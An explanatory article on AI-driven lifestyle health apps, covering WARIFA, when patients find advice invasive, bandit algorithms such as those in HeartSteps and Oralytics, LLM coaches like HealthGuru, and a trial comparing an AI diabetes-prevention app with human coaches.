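# Lifestyle advice from AI health apps and when patients find it invasive

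## What AI lifestyle apps do and what it means to find them invasive

An AI lifestyle app is a phone app that uses a learning model to choose or write personalized advice on exercise, diet, smoking or similar habits. A learning model is software that makes predictions or choices from patterns in data, without a programmer writing each rule. Developers focus on these few habits because they contribute to many diseases. Wägner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effect of a Personalized Mobile Health Intervention Using Artificial Intelligence* that chronic diseases account for 74% of deaths worldwide, and that the main ones (heart disease, chronic lung disease, cancer and type 2 diabetes) share inactivity, poor diet, smoking and alcohol as risk factors.

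The apps' selling point is personalisation, which means fitting the content, wording or timing of advice to data about one person. Researchers use the word loosely. *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies* (ten Klooster, Kip and colleagues, 2024) collects 16 definitions of it and 28 of the near-synonym "tailoring". It suggests keeping "tailoring" for if-then rules that sort people into groups, and "personalisation" for advice that uses a person's own details or an inference about that individual. In ordinary use, "personalisation" covers both.

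Most of the advice comes as nudges, which are prompts or arrangements of choices meant to steer behaviour without forbidding options or changing costs much. For example, an app might tell the user at six in the evening that they are 2,000 steps short of a goal. Charging inactive people a higher insurance premium would not be a nudge, because it makes inactivity more expensive.

### From profile to phone: the case of WARIFA

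WARIFA, short for Watching the Risk Factors, was an EU research project that built one of these apps between January 2021 and June 2025, with 12 partners in six countries. In *WARIFA*, the project's coordinator, the Norwegian Centre for E-health Research, gave the main aims as preventing melanoma, a skin cancer, by reducing sun exposure, and preventing the complications of diabetes by improving diet and activity. The finished app also covered heart disease, type 2 diabetes and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease caused by smoking and air pollution. It had extra functions for people with type 1 diabetes. Álvarez-Malé, Zamora Zamorano and colleagues (2025), in *WARIFA*, report that the developers held 18 focus groups with 142 people and 22 interviews in Norway, Spain and Romania. Topics included data privacy, simple navigation and evidence-based feedback.

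The WARIFA app bases its advice on data about the user. Wägner and colleagues gave each trial participant a wristband that recorded steps, heart rate and sleep. Participants filled in questionnaires on age, weight, smoking, drinking, eating, exercise and time in the sun, and could keep a daily diary of fruit and vegetables, alcohol, tobacco and sunscreen. If they shared their location, the app added the local air quality and ultraviolet index from public databases. The app did not use medical records, though an app run by a clinic could.

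The app then put the answers into risk calculators to estimate the user's chance of developing heart disease, type 2 diabetes or melanoma over the next ten years. Researchers had not validated a COPD calculator in Europeans, so smokers took a screening questionnaire instead. Estimates for people with type 1 diabetes relied more on models trained on data. One model estimated heart risk from a network of linked probabilities, and another predicted blood glucose 30 minutes and two hours ahead.

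The app then turned the profile into recommendations by measuring how far each habit was from a recommended target, drawing on World Health Organization guidelines, and displayed a personal list of top recommendations every day. Wägner and colleagues describe this step as rule-based, although they also say AI created the recommendations. WARIFA is therefore one of the simpler systems; more ambitious ones learn from each user's responses which message to send and when.

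The loop varied by habit. For exercise, the wristband counted steps and the app adjusted its activity suggestions to the day's total. For diet, users logged portions of fruit and vegetables, saw the past week graphed against their personal goal, and received a message about reaching it. Smokers logged tobacco in the same diary, and the app recommended seeing a doctor after a high score on the COPD questionnaire. The app treated what users did next as new data, so a walk added to the step count and a changed questionnaire answer produced new recommendations. Users could choose which parts of the app to see and set the notifications and sounds.

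Tracking the three habits requires different things of the user. The app receives step counts automatically as long as the user wears the band. It records a cigarette only if the smoker types it in, which is closer to admitting something than to being observed.

WARIFA's results support a narrower claim than the one in its final report, CORDIS's *Watching the risk factors* (CORDIS is the European Commission's database of research results). The partners state there that WARIFA "demonstrated" that AI-based risk assessment empowers citizens to adopt healthier habits. They had a prototype at level 7 on the EU's nine-step scale of technical maturity, which roughly means a working system in realistic conditions. They had also run a pilot, which was meant as a proof of concept that a single app can give advice relevant to several diseases. The report's figure of at least 20% improvement in each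 risk factor is what the partners expect of future users, not a measurement. None of the nine papers they list as main results is about changed habits. Eight concern the prediction of blood glucose or heart disease, and one concerns the recruitment of hard-to-reach groups.

Evidence on habits would have to come from the randomised trial, which ran from January to June 2025. Wägner and colleagues gave one group the full app and the other a version without personalised messages. Each participant picked a goal, such as eating more vegetables or giving up smoking, and at the end rated how far they had reached it on a ten-point scale. The team planned for 108 participants but recruited 88, with 42 in the full-app group and 46 in the control group. It had calculated that it needed 47 in each group to detect a difference of 1.3 points, so the trial is slightly too small. The control version also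 lacked the diary and the risk calculators, so a difference between the groups could not be credited to personalised messages alone. The team was still analysing the data when it published the protocol in 2026, so the word "demonstrated" was premature. The planned outcomes include usability, engagement and quality of life, but no separate measure of whether participants found the advice invasive.

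### Patients and customers

WARIFA's participants were volunteers who could withdraw at any time. Outside research, how freely people can stop using an app depends largely on how they got it. Someone who buys a commercial coach, such as Google Health Coach, chose it and can delete it, though they lose the fee and whatever help it gave. Patients usually get an app from someone with an opinion on whether they should use it.

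The longest-running example is in Germany, where doctors have been able to prescribe health apps since 2020, usually as three-month renewable subscriptions paid for by insurers. Many of these apps treat mental illness and have little to do with lifestyle, but they show how a prescription can affect a patient's choice about using an app. The Star's *Germans turn to health apps as insurers foot the bill* (2025) quotes Johannes Patze, a Frankfurt doctor who prescribes the apps "almost daily", particularly to patients on a waiting list for therapy. If these patients turn the app down, they may have no other treatment for months.

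Quite a few patients decline these apps without telling anyone. By the end of 2024, doctors and insurers had prescribed or approved more than a million of them, and patients had activated 81%, according to insurers' figures in heise online's *Insurers critique high costs and low benefits of prescription apps*. The figures don't show why patients didn't activate the rest, and forgetting and technical trouble are as plausible as objection. Patients who decline are not always giving up a proven treatment, because fewer than one in five of the 74 apps in the official directory could show a tangible benefit when they entered it, according to later insurers' figures in osna.fm's *Why Only One in Five Digital Health Tools Prove Their Worth*.

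In the United States, the way clinics are paid could lead them to press patients about their lifestyle. Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, began a ten-year programme called ACCESS in July 2026. Patients with conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure can sign up for lifestyle coaching, wearables and remote monitoring at little or no extra cost, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in long-term care. The agency that runs Medicare, CMS (2025), ties full payment to results, so a participating organisation gets less if its patients miss set targets, for example for reducing their blood pressure. Nearly 200 organisations are taking part (O'Reilly, *CMS ACCESS Model launches in July*). Patients can choose whether to join, but once they do, their clinic is paid less if their blood pressure stays up. This gives the clinic a financial reason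 to keep pressing them, which an app store doesn't have.

Some ethicists have discussed linking lifestyle apps to patients' priority for care. *Prospective Intention-Based Lifestyle Contracts* examines a contested proposal in which patients agree to change a habit, an app monitors whether they do, and the agreement affects their priority. Under such a contract, refusing the app could move a patient down the queue for care.

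### What "invasive" means here

Experienced invasiveness is a user's sense that monitoring or advice has entered a part of life where it is not wanted. Many studies call it perceived intrusiveness, but the terminology is inconsistent. *Lost in translation?*, a review of research on AI-based assisted living, found 132 articles that use "unobtrusive", "non-intrusive" or "non-invasive", often as synonyms. Some engineers called a system unobtrusive because it used wearable sensors, and others because it did not.

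Hensel and colleagues' 2006 framework for home health technology defines obtrusiveness as being undesirably prominent, physically or psychologically, and lists 22 forms of it, from noise and discomfort to embarrassment and disrupted routines. Hamblin (2017) applied this framework to English users in *Telecare, obtrusiveness, acceptance and use*. A definition more relevant to advice comes from *Contextualizing the privacy paradox*, a study of virtual fitting rooms for online shopping. It defines intrusiveness concern as discomfort when a technology encroaches too far on daily activities or personal boundaries, and treats this as different from general privacy risk.

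Both definitions define invasiveness by the user's reaction, so it can differ from invasiveness in the medical sense. In *Co-constructing stories with patients with heart failure to envision future remote care*, Nieuwenhuys, van Iterson and colleagues (2026) asked six Dutch patients to imagine a home full of health sensors. The patients resisted cameras so strongly that some preferred the idea of an implanted chip, which goes under the skin but does not film people at home.

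It helps to distinguish invasiveness from the other problems a health app can have, because people often confuse them. The law professor Daniel Solove has long argued that privacy is a cluster of distinct problems, and he lists surveillance, poor data security, and intrusion on a person's peace separately.

A data breach is a failure to keep information safe, which is different from a user finding an app invasive. If thieves copy a user's smoking diary from a company's server and the user never hears of it, the user doesn't experience the breach as an invasion. A user can also resent a message about cigarettes that they read in front of their children, even if the app is perfectly secure.

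Someone who eats plenty of vegetables but forgot to log them may shrug off an app's mistaken advice to eat more. Accurate advice can be far more unwelcome, as when an app correctly infers from a week of bad sleep and few steps that its user has been drinking.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgment, for example by playing on a fear or hiding who profits. People may not notice successful manipulation, so a survey of whether users felt intruded upon will tend to miss it. Users can also be intensely irritated by an app that hides nothing, such as one that reminds them every hour to stand up.

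Of course the problems also turn up together, and a breach that becomes public may make yesterday's harmless step counter feel like a spy.

### Where the feeling comes from, and why it matters

An app can feel invasive because it makes people feel watched. A patient in the Dutch study compared the imagined sensors to a prison anklet. Interruptions can also feel invasive if there are too many. Participants in *University students' opinions towards mobile sensing data collection* thought some notifications were helpful but said they would switch them off or delete the app if they got too many. People can also feel judged, as the heart patients expected to feel when faced with graphs they could not interpret. Finally, people can feel they are losing control. Hamblin added users' sense of control to the 2006 framework after finding that it affected whether older people accepted their devices.

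These sources can operate separately. Hamblin's 60 participants hardly mentioned privacy, and many had only a pendant alarm that does nothing until its wearer presses it. Some still felt nagged by relatives to wear it. One woman in her eighties said it was like "being at school again", though no machine was watching or advising her. An app that takes over the reminding might spare a family that friction, or the user might just feel nagged by the app instead.

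Invasiveness matters partly because patients don't benefit from advice they have muted. *How digital health tools shape emotional support experiences in cardiovascular care* describes a reversal in which the effort and worry a tool causes patients outweigh the support it gives them. The tool then adds to treatment burden, the work and strain of managing a condition. Resentment or unease can also make the data misleading. One of the Dutch patients admitted to cutting down on salt only on the day before a scheduled measurement, so any advice based on that measurement would have reflected that day rather than the patient's usual diet.

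The other reason is autonomy, a person's capacity to direct their life by values and reasons they accept as their own, and it would apply even if every message worked. A man who knows what smoking does might decide to carry on and ask his app to drop the subject. If the messages continue and he quits some months later, his lungs are better off, but someone has overridden a decision that was arguably his to make. Philosophers use the term paternalism for interfering with a person for their own good without their agreement, and they disagree about when a good outcome excuses it. The same messages would serve the autonomy of a woman who wants to quit and has asked for persistent reminders, however much they annoy her at the time.

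So the feeling of invasion is evidence that something may be wrong, but not proof. The feeling can also fade without showing whether it was justified. The Dutch patients said that monitoring bothered them most at the start and less as they got used to it, which might mean that the worry was misplaced or only that they had stopped noticing. The patient who cut down on salt before measurements thought this was a kind of cheating, but he had eaten less salt that day, and he thought that perhaps a system that stayed a little obtrusive would do him good.

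## How learning models choose the advice and the moment to send it

AI lifestyle apps mostly use one of three designs or a mixture. Some estimate a person's risk of disease and apply fixed rules to the result. Others try different messages in different situations and shift towards the ones that get a response. The newest use a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and can write advice and hold a conversation. Whichever design they choose, developers rarely measure annoyance directly. In the best-documented systems, a user's annoyance affects what the app does next only if it changes something the app already counts, such as steps.

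### Risk scores and fixed rules

WARIFA, with its risk calculators and habit targets, mainly uses the rule-based design. Developers fit the risk model in advance on the records of people whose later health is known, and write the rules that turn its result into a message. For example, a hypothetical rule could show a daily message about quitting to smokers whose ten-year risk is above 10%.

Rules like this are easy to inspect, because a developer can tell the user which answer triggered a message. But the app keeps sending the message for as long as the rule's condition holds. A smoker who has read the message forty times and decided not to quit will keep getting it unless someone has written another rule for when to stop.

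PEARL, a large exercise trial, tested a fixed design and a learning one. According to its report, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, the fixed rules relied on an assessment of each person's behaviour at the start, and the group given them showed no significant advantage. The report attributes this to static rules struggling to keep up with behaviour that changes from day to day and place to place.

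Developers can also make the risk model more responsive. *SePA* (2025) presents a coach that bases its conversations on a daily forecast of the user's risk, and contrasts it with earlier LLM coaches that mostly explain what has already happened. A forecast lets the app give advice before anything has gone wrong, which could prevent a bad day but also means telling people about problems they haven't noticed and may never have.

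### Learning from the response

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which software takes actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts its choices to make the total reward as large as possible. Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* that most of the health systems that researchers have deployed use a simple form of it, the contextual bandit. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler facing several machines can find out which pays best only by spending money on them.

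A contextual bandit has three ingredients:

- The context is what the app has on record when it makes a decision, such as the time, the weather and the user's recent steps.
- The action is what it does, which can include sending nothing.
- The reward is the number it tries to increase, such as steps in the half hour after a prompt.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines a bandit as a decision process one step long, in which today's action has no effect on tomorrow's situation. That assumption is reasonable for banner adverts shown to a stream of strangers, but poor for a person who gets five prompts a day from the same app, because irritation builds up.

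Many of these apps choose actions by Thompson sampling, a method that dates from 1933 and was originally meant for clinical trials. For each action, the app keeps a range of plausible values for how well that action works. It draws one value at random from each range and takes the action with the highest draw. An action with a short track record has a wide range, so it sometimes draws high and gets another try. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the probability of choosing an action then equals the probability that it is the best one, given the context $s$ and the history $h$ so far:

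$$\Pr(\text{choose } a) = \Pr(a \text{ has the highest expected reward} \mid s, h)$$

The arithmetic is easiest when the reward is a yes or a no. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, give the rule for that case. The app keeps two counts for each action, $\alpha$ for successes and $\beta$ for failures, which can both start at 1. After using an action and observing a result $r$ (1 for success, 0 for failure), it updates that action's counts and leaves the others alone:

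$$(\alpha, \beta) \leftarrow (\alpha + r,\ \beta + 1 - r)$$

In a made-up example, an app can send one of two evening messages, suggesting either a walk to the shop or a few flights of stairs. The user has got moving after three of four shop messages and one of four stairs messages. Starting each count at one gives (4, 2) for the shop and (2, 4) for the stairs, with average estimates of 0.67 and 0.33. The app draws 0.58 for the shop and 0.41 for the stairs, so it sends the shop message, but the user doesn't get moving. The shop counts become (4, 3) and the average estimate falls to 0.57. The chance that the app picks the stairs message next time rises from about 10% to about 18%.

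That update is all the app learns from the evening. It records a zero whether the user was tired, out at dinner or furious at a third reminder. If they had gone for a walk just to stop the phone buzzing, it would have recorded a success.

Because of the random draws, some messages are also experiments on the user. Russo and colleagues describe a choice among three actions, which had worked 600 times in 1,000 tries, 400 times in 1,000, and twice in five. A system that always chose the action with the best average would stick with the first and probably never learn whether the third was better. Thompson sampling picks the third about 18% of the time and practically never picks the second. This is an efficient way to learn, but in a health app each trial interrupts someone's day. Gazi and colleagues warn that such exploration can burden people or drive them to delete the app.

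### The HeartSteps walking prompts

The best-documented case is HeartSteps, a research app that encourages people to walk. It is a just-in-time adaptive intervention, a programme that uses current data to decide whether, when and how to prompt someone. Researchers tested the first version, which didn't learn, for 42 days with 37 inactive but healthy adults. This was a micro-randomised trial, in which each person was randomised again at every moment when the app could send a prompt. The second version, tested for 90 days in people with mildly raised blood pressure, used a learning algorithm that drew on data from the first trial. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the algorithm.

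Each user chooses five times of day, roughly two and a half hours apart, such as the morning commute and after dinner. At each time, the app decides whether to send a walking suggestion that suits the user's surroundings. The model's inputs include location, temperature, yesterday's step total and the steps taken in the previous half hour. The reward is the logarithm of the steps taken in the next half hour, which keeps one very long walk from outweighing all the other data.

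Every night the algorithm updates its estimate of how much difference a suggestion makes for that person in different situations. According to the trial's protocol, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, someone who responds in the mornings but not at work will get more suggestions in the mornings and fewer at work. If their response drops overall, the app sends fewer suggestions, "to give the individual a break".

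So far this is an ordinary Thompson sampler. Liao and colleagues added two things because they expected prompts to wear people out. One is a running measure of recent prompting, which they call dosage:

$$X_{t+1} = 0.95\,X_t + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the app has sent any prompt since the last decision time} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For a user who gets a prompt every time, dosage climbs towards 20. Once the prompts stop, it takes nearly three days to halve. The researchers chose a decay factor of 0.95 partly because, in the first trial's data, people with high recent dosage, calculated with a similarly slow decay, tended to respond less to suggestions.

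The other addition is an estimate of the delayed effect, $\eta$. The algorithm works out the future reward it can expect if it sends a prompt now and if it doesn't, at the current dosage, and $\eta$ is the difference. The app then sends a suggestion with this probability:

$$\Pr(\text{send}) = \Pr(\text{immediate effect} > \eta)$$

The algorithm becomes a plain bandit if $\eta$ is zero. When recent prompting has been heavy, $\eta$ should be large, so a suggestion needs a bigger immediate effect to be worth sending.

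Planning ahead properly would require a full model of how each person changes over time, but Gazi and colleagues explain that one user supplies too few observations, and too noisy ones, to fit such a model. HeartSteps instead uses a crude version in which prompts affect the future only through dosage, and it takes its starting values from the first trial. This makes the estimates more stable but possibly biased, since the first trial's healthy volunteers may tire of prompts at a different rate from people with raised blood pressure.

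Liao and colleagues also kept the probability of sending between 10% and 80%, so that the algorithm keeps learning and the data can be analysed statistically afterwards. As a result, someone who gets nothing out of the suggestions but is available at all five times each day will still receive one about every two days, for the sake of the research and the algorithm.

In simulations based on the first trial, the algorithm earned more total reward than a plain Thompson sampler for 29 of the 37 participants. In real use, it had problems with two of the first eight users. For one of them, the estimated benefit of a suggestion fell below zero, yet the probability of sending stayed between 20% and 40%, or one to two prompts a day. Liao and colleagues judged this "likely too much". The other user responded well at first, so the algorithm sent many suggestions. The response began to weaken around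 10 July, but the algorithm didn't begin cutting back until about 16 July. The researchers said they were revising the algorithm to address both problems.

### A prompt that pays now and costs later

Whether a learning model sends a prompt can depend on whether its reward includes later effects. Suppose a prompt adds 120 steps now but lowers the response to each of the next five prompts by 30 steps. A model rewarded only for immediate steps would send the prompt because it adds 120 steps. If the reward also included the later loss, the model would not send it, because the net effect would be 120 − (5 × 30) = −30 steps. In the HeartSteps algorithm, $\eta$ represents this later loss, which is 150 steps here.

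The result also depends on how heavily the learner discounts the future. Most methods shrink later rewards by a fixed factor per time step, which makes learning more stable. With a factor of 0.9, the value that Liao and colleagues' tuning procedure picked in each of its three simulation runs, the later loss shrinks from 150 to about 111 steps. The prompt now has a net gain of 9 steps, so the app sends it. Even if a designer includes the delayed harm in the objective, the app can still over-prompt because of a discount setting that users don't see.

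None of these calculations measure annoyance. The 30 steps represent a weaker response, which might mean that the user is annoyed, is bored or has stopped noticing the notifications. Another user might hate every prompt but walk anyway, out of guilt or because their doctor will see the figures. The later loss for that user is zero, so even a model that gives the most weight to later effects will keep sending prompts. I think the most important limitation of the whole approach is that it counts intrusion as a harm only when it makes the prompts less effective.

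### Ways of holding back

The simplest remedy is to limit how often prompts are sent. HeartSteps has at most five decision times a day for its walking suggestions, and users choose them. *Earinter* (2026) describes earbuds that detect when someone is eating too fast. The system enforces a cooldown after each prompt and varies the length of the prompts. Limits like these are easy to explain and hard for a learning algorithm to bypass. But they count all prompts equally, so a cheerful note about the weather counts as much toward the limit as a remark about someone's weight. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends that researchers publish such limits as part of the method rather than leave them hidden as implementation details.

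Designers can also charge the learner for each prompt. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this for a toothbrushing app called Oralytics, in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*. The reward is the quality of brushing, $Q$, minus a cost, $C$. Quality is the number of seconds spent brushing, less any time spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. When the app sends a message, the cost is

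$$C = \xi_1\,[\bar{B} > 111 \text{ and } \bar{A} > 0.5] + \xi_2\,[\bar{A} > 0.8]$$

where each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 if it doesn't. $\bar{B}$ is the user's average brushing quality over the past week and $\bar{A}$ is the share of recent occasions on which the app sent a message, with the latest occasions counting most. Someone who already brushes well incurs the penalty $\xi_1$ once messages arrive more than about half the time. Everyone incurs $\xi_2$ above about 80%. If the app sends nothing, the cost is zero.

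Experts on the team set these thresholds, believing that people who brush well get annoyed sooner. The belief seems plausible, but they had no data on it because neither of the two earlier brushing studies they drew on had sent any messages. They tuned the size of the penalties in simulations. The penalty is meant to make people brush more over ten weeks. The team judged the finished algorithm by brushing quality alone, without subtracting the penalties, so a version that annoyed users more but made them brush better would have scored higher.

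Availability checks rule out moments when a prompt would be dangerous or pointless. HeartSteps sends nothing if its sensors suggest the user is driving. The first version also sent nothing if the user was already walking, according to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, a reanalysis of its data. A phone can detect a moving car fairly well, but it can't tell when someone is at a funeral or arguing with a partner. The newest design in the HeartSteps line lets people switch suggestions off for a while, which helps in these situations if they remember to do it.

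Receptivity models predict when someone is willing and able to respond. *Detecting Receptivity for mHealth Interventions in the Natural Environment* (2020) reports an early test in daily life. For each message, an app picked at random among a model trained beforehand, a model that kept learning about the user, and a random time. The trained models improved receptivity by up to 40% over random timing. *Real-World Receptivity to Adaptive Mental Health Interventions* (2025) used Thompson sampling with receptivity as the reward, and looked at both whether people accepted a suggestion and whether they could carry it out at the time.

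Good timing probably makes prompts less irritating, but someone can answer a message promptly and still resent it, and a well-timed comment about drinking may be more unsettling than a badly timed one. These models also need data on where people are and what they are doing with their phones. An app may therefore have to monitor its users more closely in order to interrupt them less, and some people may not want that.

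### Can an app find out that it is annoying?

An app can ask users how committed they are to being active, but a survey is another interruption. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that decides at each step whether to ask, and then whether to send a nudge. Asking gives the algorithm an accurate reading to act on, but may make the user less engaged later. The paper shows mathematically that the benefit of asking can outweigh this harm.

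The alternative is to infer burden from behaviour. *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times* (2024), part of the redesign of HeartSteps, measures engagement by how often users have opened the app's pages over the past week, and assumes that engagement falls when notifications come too often. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) presents a learning algorithm that allows for people growing used to prompts and becoming responsive again after a pause. Neither signal is specific to annoyance, since a person who has stopped opening the app might be tired of it, on holiday, or walking every day without its help.

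ADAPT, the successor to HeartSteps, is the most careful attempt so far to separate benefit from burden. Liu and colleagues designed its algorithm for a nine-month trial, scheduled to begin in autumn 2026, of 150 heart patients in rehabilitation, about half of whom will get the learning system. The algorithm decides twice a day, Monday to Saturday, whether to send an activity suggestion. Its reward is based on a weekly questionnaire about how people feel about being active, instead of the step count used in HeartSteps. The questionnaire is closer to the user's experience than a step count, though someone who enjoys walking could still dislike the app.

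In the model behind ADAPT, a suggestion can make people look forward to activity and move more, but it can also make the app seem less useful, which weakens the benefit in later weeks. The algorithm estimates this "perceived utility" from two survey questions on usefulness and helpfulness, whether people complete the surveys, and how much they wear the wristband and open the app. The signal was weak and patchy, so Liu and colleagues fixed the formula in advance from an earlier trial and didn't let the system relearn it for each person. The system may therefore miss irritation that a patient shows in an unusual way.

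Learning is also hard because twelve decisions share a single weekly score. Liu and colleagues tested several versions of the algorithm on simulated patients modelled on 28 people from the earlier trial. Two versions did no better than sending suggestions at random half the time, even when the simulated benefit of suggestions was large. Only a version that also learned to divide the weekly score among the decisions beat random sending, and its advantage was small unless the benefit was large. They chose that version for the trial. The simulations suggest that a system that learns does not necessarily send fewer unwanted prompts.

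### What an LLM coach has to work with

To produce advice, an LLM coaching app assembles a text called the prompt, and the model continues it with a reply. The prompt typically contains standing instructions ("act as a sleep expert"), a summary of the user's data, details such as the time and the weather, the earlier conversation, and the user's latest message.

Raw sensor data is too bulky and awkward for a language model to read directly, so it has to be summarized first. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) describes a system in which users upload their Apple Health history. Software reduces it to daily figures for sleep, activity and fitness, and separate models predict stress, soreness and injury risk. The LLM can also run code, search the web and send reminder emails. The predictions were fairly rough, accounting for half of the variation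 in stress and 28% of the variation in soreness. A fluent message about how sore someone will be tomorrow can easily sound more certain than the prediction behind it.

Seven students tried the system, typically for more than an hour each, and rated every reply from one to five stars. The researchers also logged how long the students took to type, when they paused or edited, and when they switched to another browser tab. The students had consented to the study. In a commercial product, such data could reveal that a user hesitated over a question about drinking, even though the user chose not to type that.

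*Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (2026) points out that current LLM coaches mostly work from summaries of past data, without calculating how a particular person's body would respond to a change. Their advice therefore rests on rules of thumb about people in general, even when it quotes a user's own numbers from months of heart-rate and sleep records. The paper proposes adding a model that projects how an individual would respond to changes such as more exercise or sleep.

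The model's parameters don't change between conversations, so the app simulates memory by adding stored text to the prompt. This text can be the whole chat history or short notes, such as "dislikes meditation". Whether the app can bring up an old remark therefore depends on what the company keeps. A remark about drinking after a bad week could go into the notes and come up again two months later, when the user has forgotten making it. Some people would find that attentive and others creepy.

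Users also reveal more in conversation than on a form, which collects only what its designer thought to ask. With an open text box, they get better advice by explaining more, and they usually give a reason when they politely turn down a suggestion. Many of these reasons are medical or personal, and the app often sends them to an outside company that runs the model. *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models* (2026) gives this as a reason to run models on the user's own device. Doing so would reduce the exposure, but people would still reveal as much to the app.

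### HealthGuru: following the advice and overriding it

*Exploring Personalized Health Support through Data-Driven, Theory-Guided LLMs* (Wang, Griffith and colleagues, 2025) describes HealthGuru, a sleep coach that combines a bandit with an LLM. When a user asks what to do, one LLM component reads the message and chat history and selects which other components to call. The bandit then picks an activity, such as walking, yoga or reading. Its context is the time of day, temperature and weather, and its reward is the sleep score from the user's Oura ring, a wearable sensor.

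HealthGuru doesn't use Thompson sampling. Its method, LinUCB, gives each activity a score and takes the highest:

$$\text{score} = \text{expected sleep score} + \alpha \times \text{uncertainty}$$

The second term is a bonus for activities the system has little data on. The designer chooses $\alpha$, and a larger value means more experimenting. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the success counts in the Thompson example.

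After the bandit picks an activity, an LLM adapts it to the situation, for example by moving a run to a treadmill if it is raining. Another component chooses one of seven persuasive techniques, such as goal-setting, feedback or emotional support, and a final component writes the reply. On a sunny 81°F (27°C) day, HealthGuru suggested a run in the late afternoon to avoid the worst of the heat, and explained the benefits.

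Sixteen people used HealthGuru for 20 days and a simpler chatbot for another 20. In daily reports, they said they followed a median of 48% of HealthGuru's suggestions and 37% of the simpler chatbot's. They slept 22 minutes longer with HealthGuru, but their sleep scores, which the bandit was designed to raise, were not significantly different. Neither result is very firm because there were so few participants.

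Several participants liked how easily they could override HealthGuru's suggestions. One was recovering from COVID when it suggested a walk outside. He told it so, and it offered 15 to 30 minutes of gentle stretching and yoga instead. Another said they disliked meditation, got breathing exercises, and felt that the chatbot "really listened". This is a much better experience than dismissing the same notification every day. But the first user had to reveal an illness in the conversation to get different advice, even though the researchers had told participants not to enter sensitive content and had left illness and medication out of the bandit's context partly for privacy reasons.

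An override may not last, either. The bandit's published update rule credits the suggested activity with the sleep score that follows, whether or not the user did it, so a walk that someone refused can get credit for a good night's sleep. Wang and colleagues describe no step that passes a refusal back to the bandit. It could therefore keep picking meditation for the person who dislikes it, and the LLM would have only the chat history to help it correct that choice.

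Other comments were about control. One participant objected when the app suggested a walk because it was sunny, although they felt dehydrated and wanted to rest. Another remarked, "I find myself following the chatbot's advice more often than not." This participant may have been satisfied, or slightly worried about how much they deferred to the chatbot. Wang and colleagues took the remark as a reason to present advice as suggestions and to be open about the system's limits.

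Some participants found the suggestions repetitive over time and lost interest in checking in. They asked for push notifications to mark progress and track goals, and didn't complain of too many prompts. But the participants were volunteers, and 13 of the 16 had described themselves as very or extremely motivated to sleep better. Patients whose clinic had signed them up might well want fewer prompts. Wang and colleagues suggest letting people set how often they get recommendations and what kind they get. The app would then have direct information about unwanted advice and wouldn't have to infer it from a step count.

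## Trials of whether tailored advice improves health

Randomised trials so far suggest that AI lifestyle apps bring modest benefits. How much tailoring contributes is less clear, because most trials compare a complete app with a human coach or ordinary care, and the app comes with other things that could help, such as a step counter or a set of scales. Researchers have also rarely asked participants whether the advice felt intrusive, or asked dropouts why they left.

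### An AI programme against human coaches

The strongest trial concerns people with prediabetes, whose blood sugar is above normal but below the threshold for diabetes. In the United States they can join the Diabetes Prevention Program (DPP), a year-long course on losing weight, eating better and exercising. The original programme cut new cases of diabetes by 58%, but the national version reaches only 1% of eligible people, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds April 3, 2026* (2026). An app could reach more of them, which would help if it works about as well as a human coach.

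*An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) compared an app called Sweetch with a course that human coaches led remotely. The trial randomly referred 368 overweight or obese adults with prediabetes (median age 58), 183 to the app, which came with a digital scale, and 185 to the course. Both programmes lasted 12 months, and the research team didn't press participants to use them. Sweetch has no human coach. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adapts its notifications to each user, based on the phone's location, motion sensor and calendar as well as the user's meals and weight.

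To count as a success, a participant had to stay below the diabetes threshold all year on HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over roughly the past three months. They also had to do at least one of these things by the end:

- lose at least 5% of their body weight
- lose at least 4% and exercise for at least 150 minutes a week
- lower their HbA1c by at least 0.2 percentage points.

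In the app group 58 of 183 people succeeded (31.7%), and in the human-led group 59 of 185 (31.9%). Mathioudakis and colleagues call the app "noninferior", which is a weaker claim than "equally good". In a noninferiority trial, researchers decide in advance how much worse a new treatment could be and still be acceptable. They then check whether the data rule out anything worse than that. Here the margin was 15 percentage points, so the app would pass if

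$$\text{lower confidence limit of } (p_{\text{app}} - p_{\text{human}}) > -15 \text{ points}$$

where each $p$ is the share of people who succeeded. The observed difference was −0.2 points and its lower 95% confidence limit was −8.2, so the app passed. It might really be a few points worse than human coaches, or a few points better, but a shortfall of more than about eight points is unlikely.

The margin was generous enough that if human coaches succeeded with 32% of people, an app that succeeded with only 17% would fall just inside it. The actual result was comfortably better, and Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) is a fair headline for it.

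The size of those benefits is harder to judge because every participant was referred to one programme or the other, so nobody knows how many would have succeeded with neither. Some people's HbA1c would fall by 0.2 points through ordinary fluctuation. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a systematic review, reports that among people who started with an HbA1c in the prediabetes range, 27% in each group met the blood sugar target. Fewer people managed the 5% weight loss, about 17% with the app and 20% with human coaches.

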